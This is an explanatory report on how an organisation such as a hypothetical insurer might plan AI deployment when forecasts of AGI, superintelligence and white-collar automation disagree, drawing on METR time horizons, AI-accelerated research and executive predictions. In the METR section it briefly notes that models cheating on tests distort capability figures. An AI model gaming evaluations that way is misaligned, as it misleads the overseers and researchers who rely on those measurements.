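# How to Choose an AI Deployment Strategy When Capability Forecasts Disagree

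## The deployment decision and the terms it needs

An AI deployment strategy is an organisation's plan for which AI systems to use, on which work, with how much autonomy, and in what order. Banks, hospitals, law firms and government offices need such a plan once AI can read documents and write letters well enough to be worth paying for. Planning is hard because a plan's value depends on what AI will be able to do several years from now, and well-informed people disagree by decades about when particular capabilities will arrive. A manager who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 has reason to prepare at once, while one who expects slow change has reason to spend the money elsewhere, and both can cite serious researchers.

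### What an organisation decides

A hypothetical insurer with 400 claims handlers must settle its plan for the next five years. A handler reads a claim, checks it against the policy, asks for missing papers, decides what to pay and explains the decision to the customer. The insurer could give any of these steps to an AI system, but they differ in how much judgment they take and how easily errors are found. Copying figures from a repair invoice into a database is dull work, and rechecking the invoice exposes any error. Deciding whether a driver's neck injury will need two more years of treatment takes judgment, and a bad decision may stay hidden until the case reaches court.

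The insurer also chooses how much autonomy to give the system for each piece of work. It might let the system draft letters that a handler corrects and sends, settle claims below a certain sum with a handler checking a sample afterwards, or settle a whole class of claims so that people see only the complaints. Besides paying for the software, the insurer must connect the system to its old records, pay people to check the output, retrain staff and compensate customers for mistakes.

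Some of these steps are easy to reverse. The insurer can cancel a monthly subscription, or return a class of claims to its handlers while they are still on the payroll. It cannot so easily rehire 300 experienced people after they have found other jobs, or get out of a ten-year contract with one supplier. Many steps also become harder to reverse with time. Handlers can take back work they did last month, but perhaps not work that nobody in the building has done for three years. Waiting is also partly irreversible, since the insurer cannot recover a year in which it might have learned how AI performs on its own claims. A planner who relies on a disputed forecast may well be wrong, and a reversible step limits the damage if so.

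A developer of frontier models, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, must decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Its mistakes can harm people who have never dealt with it, whereas the insurer's mistakes mostly harm the insurer and its customers. A developer can later restrict or withdraw a model that it offers over the internet, but it cannot recall copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model.

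Developers also have to act earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, point out that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it. An insurer has no such reason to act on a laboratory result, because it needs a product that works on its claims, which may come much later.

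### Three dates that people confuse

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of AI into three stages:

- **Capability existence** is the first time that a system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that developed it.
- **Operational deployment** comes when organisations have built the ability into widely used products or workflows, though broad effects on society do not yet show.
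- **Societal transformation onset** comes when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale.

Suppose a laboratory demonstrates a system in 2027 that handles injury claims as well as a senior handler. Insurers might be using it routinely by 2030, after testing it, connecting it to their records and satisfying their regulators. Employment across the trade might not visibly change until some years later. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different events.

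Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be for AI. The usual historical comparison is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and add that sufficiently capable AI might even speed up its own deployment. The ChatGPT figure seems weak evidence for an insurer, because opening a chat window takes a minute and doesn't change who has authority to pay a claim. But the factory comparison is also unreliable, because a software supplier can reach every customer at once through the internet. Economists use the term "diffusion" for the process by which organisations come to use what a technology can do, and diffusion is itself a subject of dispute.

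The stages matter because organisations need lead time, which is the time it takes to get ready for a change after deciding to make it. Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes and portable benefits take governments years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that waits to see workers lose their jobs will have these things ready too late. The same holds on a smaller scale for the insurer. If it needs two years to put its records in order and train its staff, it cannot wait for national employment statistics before it begins.

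Language models wrote most of this source's prose under the direction of the four researchers, who say they checked every reference. This is little reason to doubt the three stages, which readers can judge on their merits, but the historical figures are second-hand.

### AGI, superintelligence and white-collar automation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all cognitive work. White-collar automation means that AI actually does most of the work that people now do at computers. AGI and superintelligence are levels of capability that a single system in a laboratory could reach, whereas white-collar automation requires thousands of organisations to change how they work.

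Researchers disagree on the details. Some forecasters compare AI with a typical worker, others with the best professionals in each field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. It describes several routes by which AI might get there from AGI and the obstacles on each, but leaves open how long it would take. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that AGI is a useful idea, since humans are not truly general either. They would rather ask how well AI can learn to outdo people at particular tasks that matter. That question is useful to an insurer, which needs to know how well AI can handle claims.

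White-collar automation could also become extensive without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues argue that even if the best models stopped improving, their current capabilities would become cheap and widely available. Their conservative estimate is that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. If that continued for the insurer's five years, the cost would fall about a thousandfold (4⁵ = 1,024). They acknowledge that it could fall less, for instance if useful work comes to need much larger models. Conversely, a developer could build a superintelligent system and keep it to itself, while claims departments carried on much as before.

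Many of the forecasts cited in arguments about superintelligence are for AGI or something narrower. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three prominent ones, none of which is for superintelligence. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning a system that can take over the programming at an AI company. LEAP, an expert panel, gives a median date of 2050 for AI that beats professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person.

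Some people predict superintelligence itself. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner puts it a year to 18 months away, and Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, as writing that it "is arriving". Turner also said that models were already superintelligent in mathematics in many ways but still lacked common sense in places. These are informed opinions, but neither article reports a test for telling whether superintelligence has arrived, and an insurer could not use them to work out when a machine will assess an injury claim.

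Recent US government usage has added to the confusion. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the statutory definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a program that flags suspicious claims would presumably qualify.

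Forecasts can differ by decades depending on the definition used. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for "full automation of labor" was 2116. In war games that RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had. Clearer terms would not end the dispute, because people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about dates.

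### Risk, deep uncertainty and the use of a forecast

A motor insurer does not know which of its customers will crash next year, but two actuaries working from its decades of records will predict roughly the same number of crashes. This is risk in the technical sense, where the outcome is unknown but the parties can agree on the probabilities.

London's flood defences are a different sort of problem. Thorstad, in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, describes how planners had to decide how high to build the wall along the Thames estuary for it to last until 2100. A low wall could let the river flood the city, and a needlessly high one would waste taxpayers' money. Climate models perform poorly over such a long period and are not reliable guides to local conditions, so the planners had no agreed probabilities to work from. This is a case of deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making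 under Deep Uncertainty* describes as a situation where experts or interested parties may not know or be able to agree on how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes.

The insurer has trouble with all three. Its directors may disagree about whether present methods of building AI will keep improving or stall, and about the chance of a dependable claims system by 2029. They may also differ on how to weigh faster payments to customers against the jobs of 400 people, which no forecast can settle.

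Past cases cannot show whether a probability about AGI is accurate, because AGI has not yet arrived and nobody has a track record of predicting it. A sceptic might reply, with some justice, that a manager can always write down a probability and that anyone who acts is betting on one anyway. But if one director writes 10% and another 80%, the manager cannot tell which is nearer, and averaging the two gives 45%, which neither director believes. Genewein and colleagues add that where growth may be exponential, small differences in assumptions lead to very large differences in outcome, so a median forecast may be of little use for a decision. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, goes further and argues that under such conditions, advice built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

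The directors often do not need to agree on a forecast, because it matters to the decision only if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose the insurer works out that committing to AI now beats waiting if the chance of a dependable claims system within three years is above 40%. One director puts the chance at 50% and another at 90%. Both estimates are above 40%, so both directors should vote to commit. If the break-even chance were 70%, they should vote differently, and it would be worth spending some money to find out who is right.

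Whether AGI arrives in 2047 or 2060 also makes little difference to a plan that ends in five years, unless one of its steps binds the insurer for much longer.

Sarma and colleagues sort public policies along these lines, into those worth having on any timeline and those that make sense only on some. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some stated capability or effect. The insurer can sort its own decisions the same way. Good records of how its handlers decide difficult claims would help it test an AI system, and would help it train new staff if the system performed poorly. It makes sense to stop hiring handlers only if automation comes fairly soon.

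### The insurer's three options

The insurer could commit fully now. It would sign a long contract for the best system on the market, redesign the department around it, give the system authority to settle most claims, and cut the number of handlers on a fixed timetable. This option gives the insurer the earliest start and the most practice. But it also includes nearly all the steps that are hard to undo, and it depends on the system becoming good at difficult claims before the people who understand them have left.

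It could wait, keeping its handlers and present methods, and revisit the question in a few years. It would avoid paying for a system that something better may soon replace. But it would learn little about how AI performs on its own claims, and its lead time would not start until it decided to act.

Or the insurer could proceed in stages. It would deploy AI now on work that is easy to check, such as reading invoices, and run pilots on the rest. These limited trials would build its own ability to use AI without committing it to full deployment. It would set up its systems so that it could swap in a better model without rebuilding everything around it, and it would keep enough experienced handlers to take work back. But for some years the insurer would pay for two ways of working at once, and a rival that committed early and guessed right could be settling claims more cheaply throughout that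 time.

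## Arguments about when superintelligence will arrive

The insurer's choice depends partly on how good AI will be at difficult claims within a few years. People who expect superintelligence soon give the most dramatic answers. They argue that AI has improved quickly and now does part of the research that produces better AI, so each advance will speed up the next. The main sceptics agree that AI has improved quickly and helps researchers, but they doubt that it helps enough to keep progress accelerating, or that such acceleration would reach far beyond work like programming.

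### How fast AI has improved

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and several co-authors there proposed rating a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the nonprofit times experienced professionals on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs a model six times on each. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needed. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes.

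Ziegler and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. By April 2026 the AI Futures Project put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, partly because METR's revised set of tasks gave a steeper trend (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). A model with a 16-hour horizon needs seven more doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. That takes 28 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and just over four years if it doubles every seven.

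Both extrapolations go beyond what METR can measure, since it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Models that cheat on the tests also distort the figures. A long horizon means less for an employer than it seems to, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it times start without background knowledge of them. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a new contractor's day than to an experienced employee's. Performance can also be uneven at the 50% horizon. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

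An insurer would want a success rate well above 80% before letting a system settle claims unsupervised. METR says that the task lengths AI can complete with 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard should delay when AI reaches a given task length without slowing the growth. But METR has no good measurement at 99% success, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

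The research organisation Epoch AI uses a broader measure, its Capabilities Index. The index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, which Epoch believes has risen faster since early 2024 (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Its points have no natural unit, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate from Epoch's data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that ten times as much training compute is associated with about 15 more points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

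### How much AI contributes to AI research

Most figures on AI's contribution to AI research come from the AI companies themselves. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) gives two. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development, with people supervising only the general direction, up from about 1% earlier in the year. In September OpenAI reported that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Cunningham and colleagues add that code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measures activity, and progress may not have risen by as much.

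Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary so much that they are hard to use. Technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an average of 12 times among employees who used Anthropic's best unreleased model. People may be poor judges of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI made software developers less productive.

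METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is better evidence because outsiders did the measuring. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of Epoch's index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the rates as about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year after.

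METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. On those figures, AI alone would be raising the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72).

The estimate is fragile, though. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That motive is reasonable, but readers still have to take the central causal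 claim largely on trust.

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends a good deal on whether unreleased models are counted. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Outsiders could therefore reasonably have seen no acceleration in the summer of 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

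### Whether progress feeds on itself

Suppose AI doubles the speed of a laboratory's research and the effect then stays constant. The laboratory makes two years of progress every year, so it reaches every later milestone sooner, but its pace doesn't rise again. For progress to run away, each improvement has to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this balance as a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, and small gains compound when it is above one. In this model, a laboratory can make fast progress while the number is below one, and the number can pass one before anyone notices a change of pace. METR's doubling therefore doesn't show whether the number is above one.

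Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to estimate the balance. In their model AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1.

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch's data to set the response of capability to better algorithms at 6.5. To sustain an acceleration, the remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They spread the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and get about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which is too little.

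This calculation is mainly useful for showing how much depends on two poorly known inputs. The economists themselves think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain were 1.4, at the low end of METR's survey, the return would be about 2% a point, and the feedback would have to be about seven times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam similarly estimated that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

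But the economists also list a newer estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. That figure puts the return to research at about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3) and lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which the 9% exceeds. Research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again.

Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They and their co-authors also expect the return per point to be rising.

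The later figures from Anthropic's staff allow a rough check. Their average of 12 was double what they had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. A doubling meets the 15% threshold only if the newer model is at most about five points better (1.15⁵ ≈ 2). At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain five points in about two months, so over a few months the return would still be somewhat under the threshold. This assumes that the self-reports are accurate and that Anthropic's index is equivalent to Epoch's. The result is close enough that a manager shouldn't base a plan on whether the return meets the threshold.

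Even a self-improvement loop strong enough to accelerate AI progress today could weaken. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that adding agents to a problem brings more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

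Laboratories could also run short of electricity, capital or computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

The philosopher Toby Ord identifies a mathematical limit on the most extreme scenarios. For growth to head towards infinity at a fixed date, the time between one generation of AI and the next must shrink rapidly towards zero. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, which is quick but leaves the time between generations far from zero. Ord's result offers limited reassurance, because he also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.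 A planner with a five-year horizon would have trouble telling the two kinds of growth apart.

### From AI research to other work

Even if AI research sped itself up, the gains might be limited to AI research and similar fields. Much of METR's evidence comes from benchmarks with clear right answers, and Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining progress is more likely at first in areas such as software and mathematics, where a system can check its own results. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research was automated, arguing that a system also needs practice in the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, argues that Anthropic has shown only faster coding under human control and that AGI will need new ideas. He was replying to Anthropic's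 *When AI builds itself*, in which the company acknowledged that "we are not there yet" on fully self-directed development.

Some of the best evidence for this kind of doubt comes from other companies' internal data. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the popular forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that the tasks AI can finish in real research are much shorter than METR's trend would suggest. The length of tasks that AI could complete at an 80% success rate in OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. These findings are a serious problem for anyone who uses METR's chart to predict when superintelligence will arrive. They don't contradict METR's assessment of Anthropic, however, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not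 released comparable figures.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI will overcome the messiness of research. In an argument that Noahpinion quotes, he points out that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 one solved a famous open problem in mathematics within 88 hours. He argues that AI research rewards the same mix of persistence and broad skill as that problem. He may be right about AI research, where experiments produce a score. The comparison is weaker for judging how long a neck injury will last, because nobody can run that experiment thousands of times overnight.

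### What forecasters predict

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts three times in 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in using METR's time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and came to prefer extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers.

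Within a week of METR publishing its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. The same newsletter puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at slightly less than half.

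Larger groups give later dates, but their dates have also shifted. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how, within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus went from AGI being about 50 years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues discuss the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median a year before. They also report that rewording the question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

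| Forecaster | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Write software so well that an AI company would sooner lose its engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Replace all human researchers at an AI company | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures, November 2026, as thezvi quotes it | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
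| Ord, in the Forethought essay | Double the rate of scientific progress, and be able to take over the world if its goals were bad | Median 2038 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023, in Sarma and colleagues | Outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| LEAP expert panel, 2026 | Beat professionals in the top tenth at non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |

Differences in definition explain only part of this spread. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower feat than doubling the rate of science, but forecasts differ even for similar capabilities. The AI Futures forecasters give roughly even odds that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028, while the LEAP panel's median date for AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work is 2050. The panel answered before METR published its assessment, which may account for some of the gap.

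The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. A manager who accepts the 2027 date without adjusting it also assumes that this effort will fail.

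### How uncertain each forecaster is

A median is only a small part of what a forecaster believes. Before the November revision, Kokotajlo published a full probability distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the Forethought essay goes through it in detail. The single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he put 80% of the probability between 2027 and some year after 2050.

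Ord divides the same distribution by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to everything later. So one of the best-known advocates of short timelines thought there was a 37% chance that such AI would not exist by January 2033, by which time the insurer's five-year plan will have ended. If the insurer cut its handlers on a fixed timetable because "Kokotajlo says 2030", it would be ignoring more than a third of the probability in his forecast. Ord's own distribution is wider, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

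Rival forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest. Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but each forecaster gave substantial probability to years that the others favoured. Ord thinks some public disagreement comes from people emphasising different parts of similar distributions. One person may stress that the world could change within a few years while another stresses that it will more likely take 10 or 20, and both can be right.

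### Why the track record is thin

AGI doesn't exist yet, so forecasters can only be judged on how well they have predicted AI progress so far. Their recent predictions have been too cautious. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to acceleration as strong as METR found, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Naam, who argues for later dates, also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. But a forecaster who predicts next year's benchmark scores well can still be wrong about how high a score superintelligence requires.

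The deadlines for some early forecasts are approaching. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Even after 2027, people may not agree on whether he was right. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which looks sharp from the valley but has no clear edge for hikers who walk into it.

Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence when they are responding to the same source. Sarma and colleagues reasonably treat the shift towards earlier dates as stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. When many forecasters moved their dates to 2027 in November 2026, they didn't have that range of support. The AI Futures forecasters called METR's assessment the biggest reason for their change, and many others revised their views in response to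 it. Much of their agreement therefore rests on one study of one company, and most of the study's best evidence is redacted.

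## Arguments about when white-collar work will be automated at scale

The best-known forecasts that AI will soon automate office work come from executives of AI companies. News reports have often overstated these forecasts, and the executives have since qualified some of them.

### What the executives predicted

Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, gave the shortest forecast in a video interview with the Financial Times in February 2026. TechRadar's *'I think we’re going to have a human-level performance'* quotes him as expecting human-level performance "on most, if not all, professional tasks". He named lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, and said "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which would be by August 2027.

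Anthropic's Dario Amodei made an earlier forecast with a longer time frame. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. He said only that this could happen and gave no probability, so it will be hard to tell whether he was wrong.

The headline of Angelo (2026), *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, changed Suleyman's "most of those tasks" to "all white-collar work". Fortune (2026) later left "entry-level" out of Amodei's forecast, and Mousicos (2026), in *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*, wrote that he had predicted AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. Some articles also report old forecasts as news. In November 2026, Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*,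 reported a warning that Amodei had given in a television interview a year earlier. A manager who took it for a new forecast would count the same opinion twice.

### What they later took back

In June 2026 The Verge published a Decoder podcast interview, *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, in which the host read Suleyman's sentence back to him and asked whether he still held to the timeline. Suleyman replied that he had said tasks, not jobs. He argued that a job consists of many tasks and that people freed from the routine ones would spend more time on judgment. The host objected that the original sentence named whole professions. Suleyman insisted that his views had not changed, but allowed that the automation of "tasks, jobs, roles" might take a few years, a decade or 20 years. So he rejected the inference that lawyers would lose their jobs by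 2027, but did not clearly withdraw the forecast about their tasks.

A few months later, Suleyman shared a very different estimate. According to Rediff's *'AI may replace only 5% of human work over next decade'*, he posted a summary of an essay by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, who expects AI to replace only about 5% of what people do over ten years. Suleyman may not agree with the figure, since he was promoting a magazine that his own division publishes. But if he does agree, it is hard to see how most professional tasks could be automated by August 2027.

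Amodei softened his forecast in May 2026, but only briefly. Lichtenberg (2026) traces the changes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. In January, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which will expand to fill their time and make them ten times as productive. In June, he argued that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology, and asked governments to consider wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published with his June essay, includes measures for a scenario with 10% unemployment.

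Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the clearest admission of error. He said in May 2026 that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and, as Mousicos reports, that his "intuitions were just off". He had also tried letting AI handle his messages and email, but went back to answering them himself.

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he had seen no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. He also did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. His forecast and Amodei's cover different periods, although Lichtenberg's headline presents McCrory's view as a refutation of Amodei.

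| Forecaster | Forecast | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | AI will fully automate most tasks in office professions | By August 2027 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI will not noticeably raise US unemployment | Until July 2027 |
| Acemoglu, 2024, repeated in 2026 | AI will replace about 5% of what people do | Until about 2034 |

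Unemployment could stay level until July 2027 and then rise sharply, in which case both McCrory and Amodei would be right. McCrory's evidence still counts against the early part of Amodei's range, but it is much less informative about 2029, when the insurer's five-year plan will still be running.

The executives also have incentives to make both alarming forecasts, which advertise the power of their products, and reassuring ones, which help with politicians and customers. The Verge's host suggested to Suleyman that public hostility to AI had changed how the industry talked about jobs, but Suleyman denied that this was true of him. These incentives are a reason to judge the forecasts by the arguments behind them, though they do not make the forecasts wrong.

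### Why automation could come quickly

The argument that white-collar work will be automated quickly starts with AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal. At an insurer, a chatbot can draft a letter to a claimant, but a claims handler still has to open the file, find the policy and send the letter. An agent that did all of this could take over the whole claim, without a person to connect the steps.

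Suleyman expects agents to reach this level because of AI's progress so far. He told Decoder that over 15 years developers had increased the computing power applied to essentially one type of model a trillionfold, and that performance had improved steadily with each tenfold increase. He expects further increases to bring many other tasks the kind of change that programming had seen in the previous six months.

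The host, who trained as a lawyer, doubted the comparison because a computer shows at once whether code runs, whereas a lawyer may learn of a mistake from an angry judge. Suleyman answered that programming also takes judgment, since code can run and still be badly designed or not what the customer wanted. He added that his AI assistant now wrote a better daily briefing than his chief of staff. His first answer is somewhat convincing. The second is weak evidence, because writing briefings is one of a chief of staff's many tasks, and Suleyman was judging a product that his company sells.

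Falling prices and easy distribution would then help agents spread. If the cost of a fixed AI task keeps falling as Genewein and colleagues estimate, an agent that costs as much as a handler in one year could be far cheaper two years later. Firms would also not need to install machinery. Suleyman says 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. Microsoft could therefore offer an agent to nearly all of them inside software they already use.

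Some people who expect very capable AI soon still allow for a delay before it leaves people permanently unemployed. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* reports that Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, expects AI to match or exceed top experts in nearly every field around the end of 2027. Lin thinks that almost everyone will eventually become permanently unemployable, but he expects people to lose their present jobs first and move briefly into new ones.

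### Errors over many steps

Small error rates become large ones when a task has many steps. If an agent completes each step correctly 95% of the time and a claim takes 20 steps, it will complete the whole claim without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). Raising the rate to 99% per step increases the share of claims completed correctly to 82%. To complete 95% of claims correctly, the agent would need to succeed at about 99.7% of steps.

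This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its mistakes would have an effective success rate of 97.5% per step and would complete about 60% of claims correctly. The same arithmetic shows how automation could arrive abruptly. An increase of less than five percentage points in the success rate per step, from 95% to 99.7%, would take the agent from failing at most claims to completing nearly all of them.

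Even highly accurate software may still need a person to check its work. Acemoglu has used speech recognition software to write since 1997. One version was advertised as 99% accurate, but the remaining 1% could change the meaning of a sentence, so he had to reread every email, according to the Russian edition of Inc.'s account of his essay. At that rate, a 300-word letter contains about three wrong words, and the writer has to read the whole letter to find them.

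### Tacit knowledge and liability

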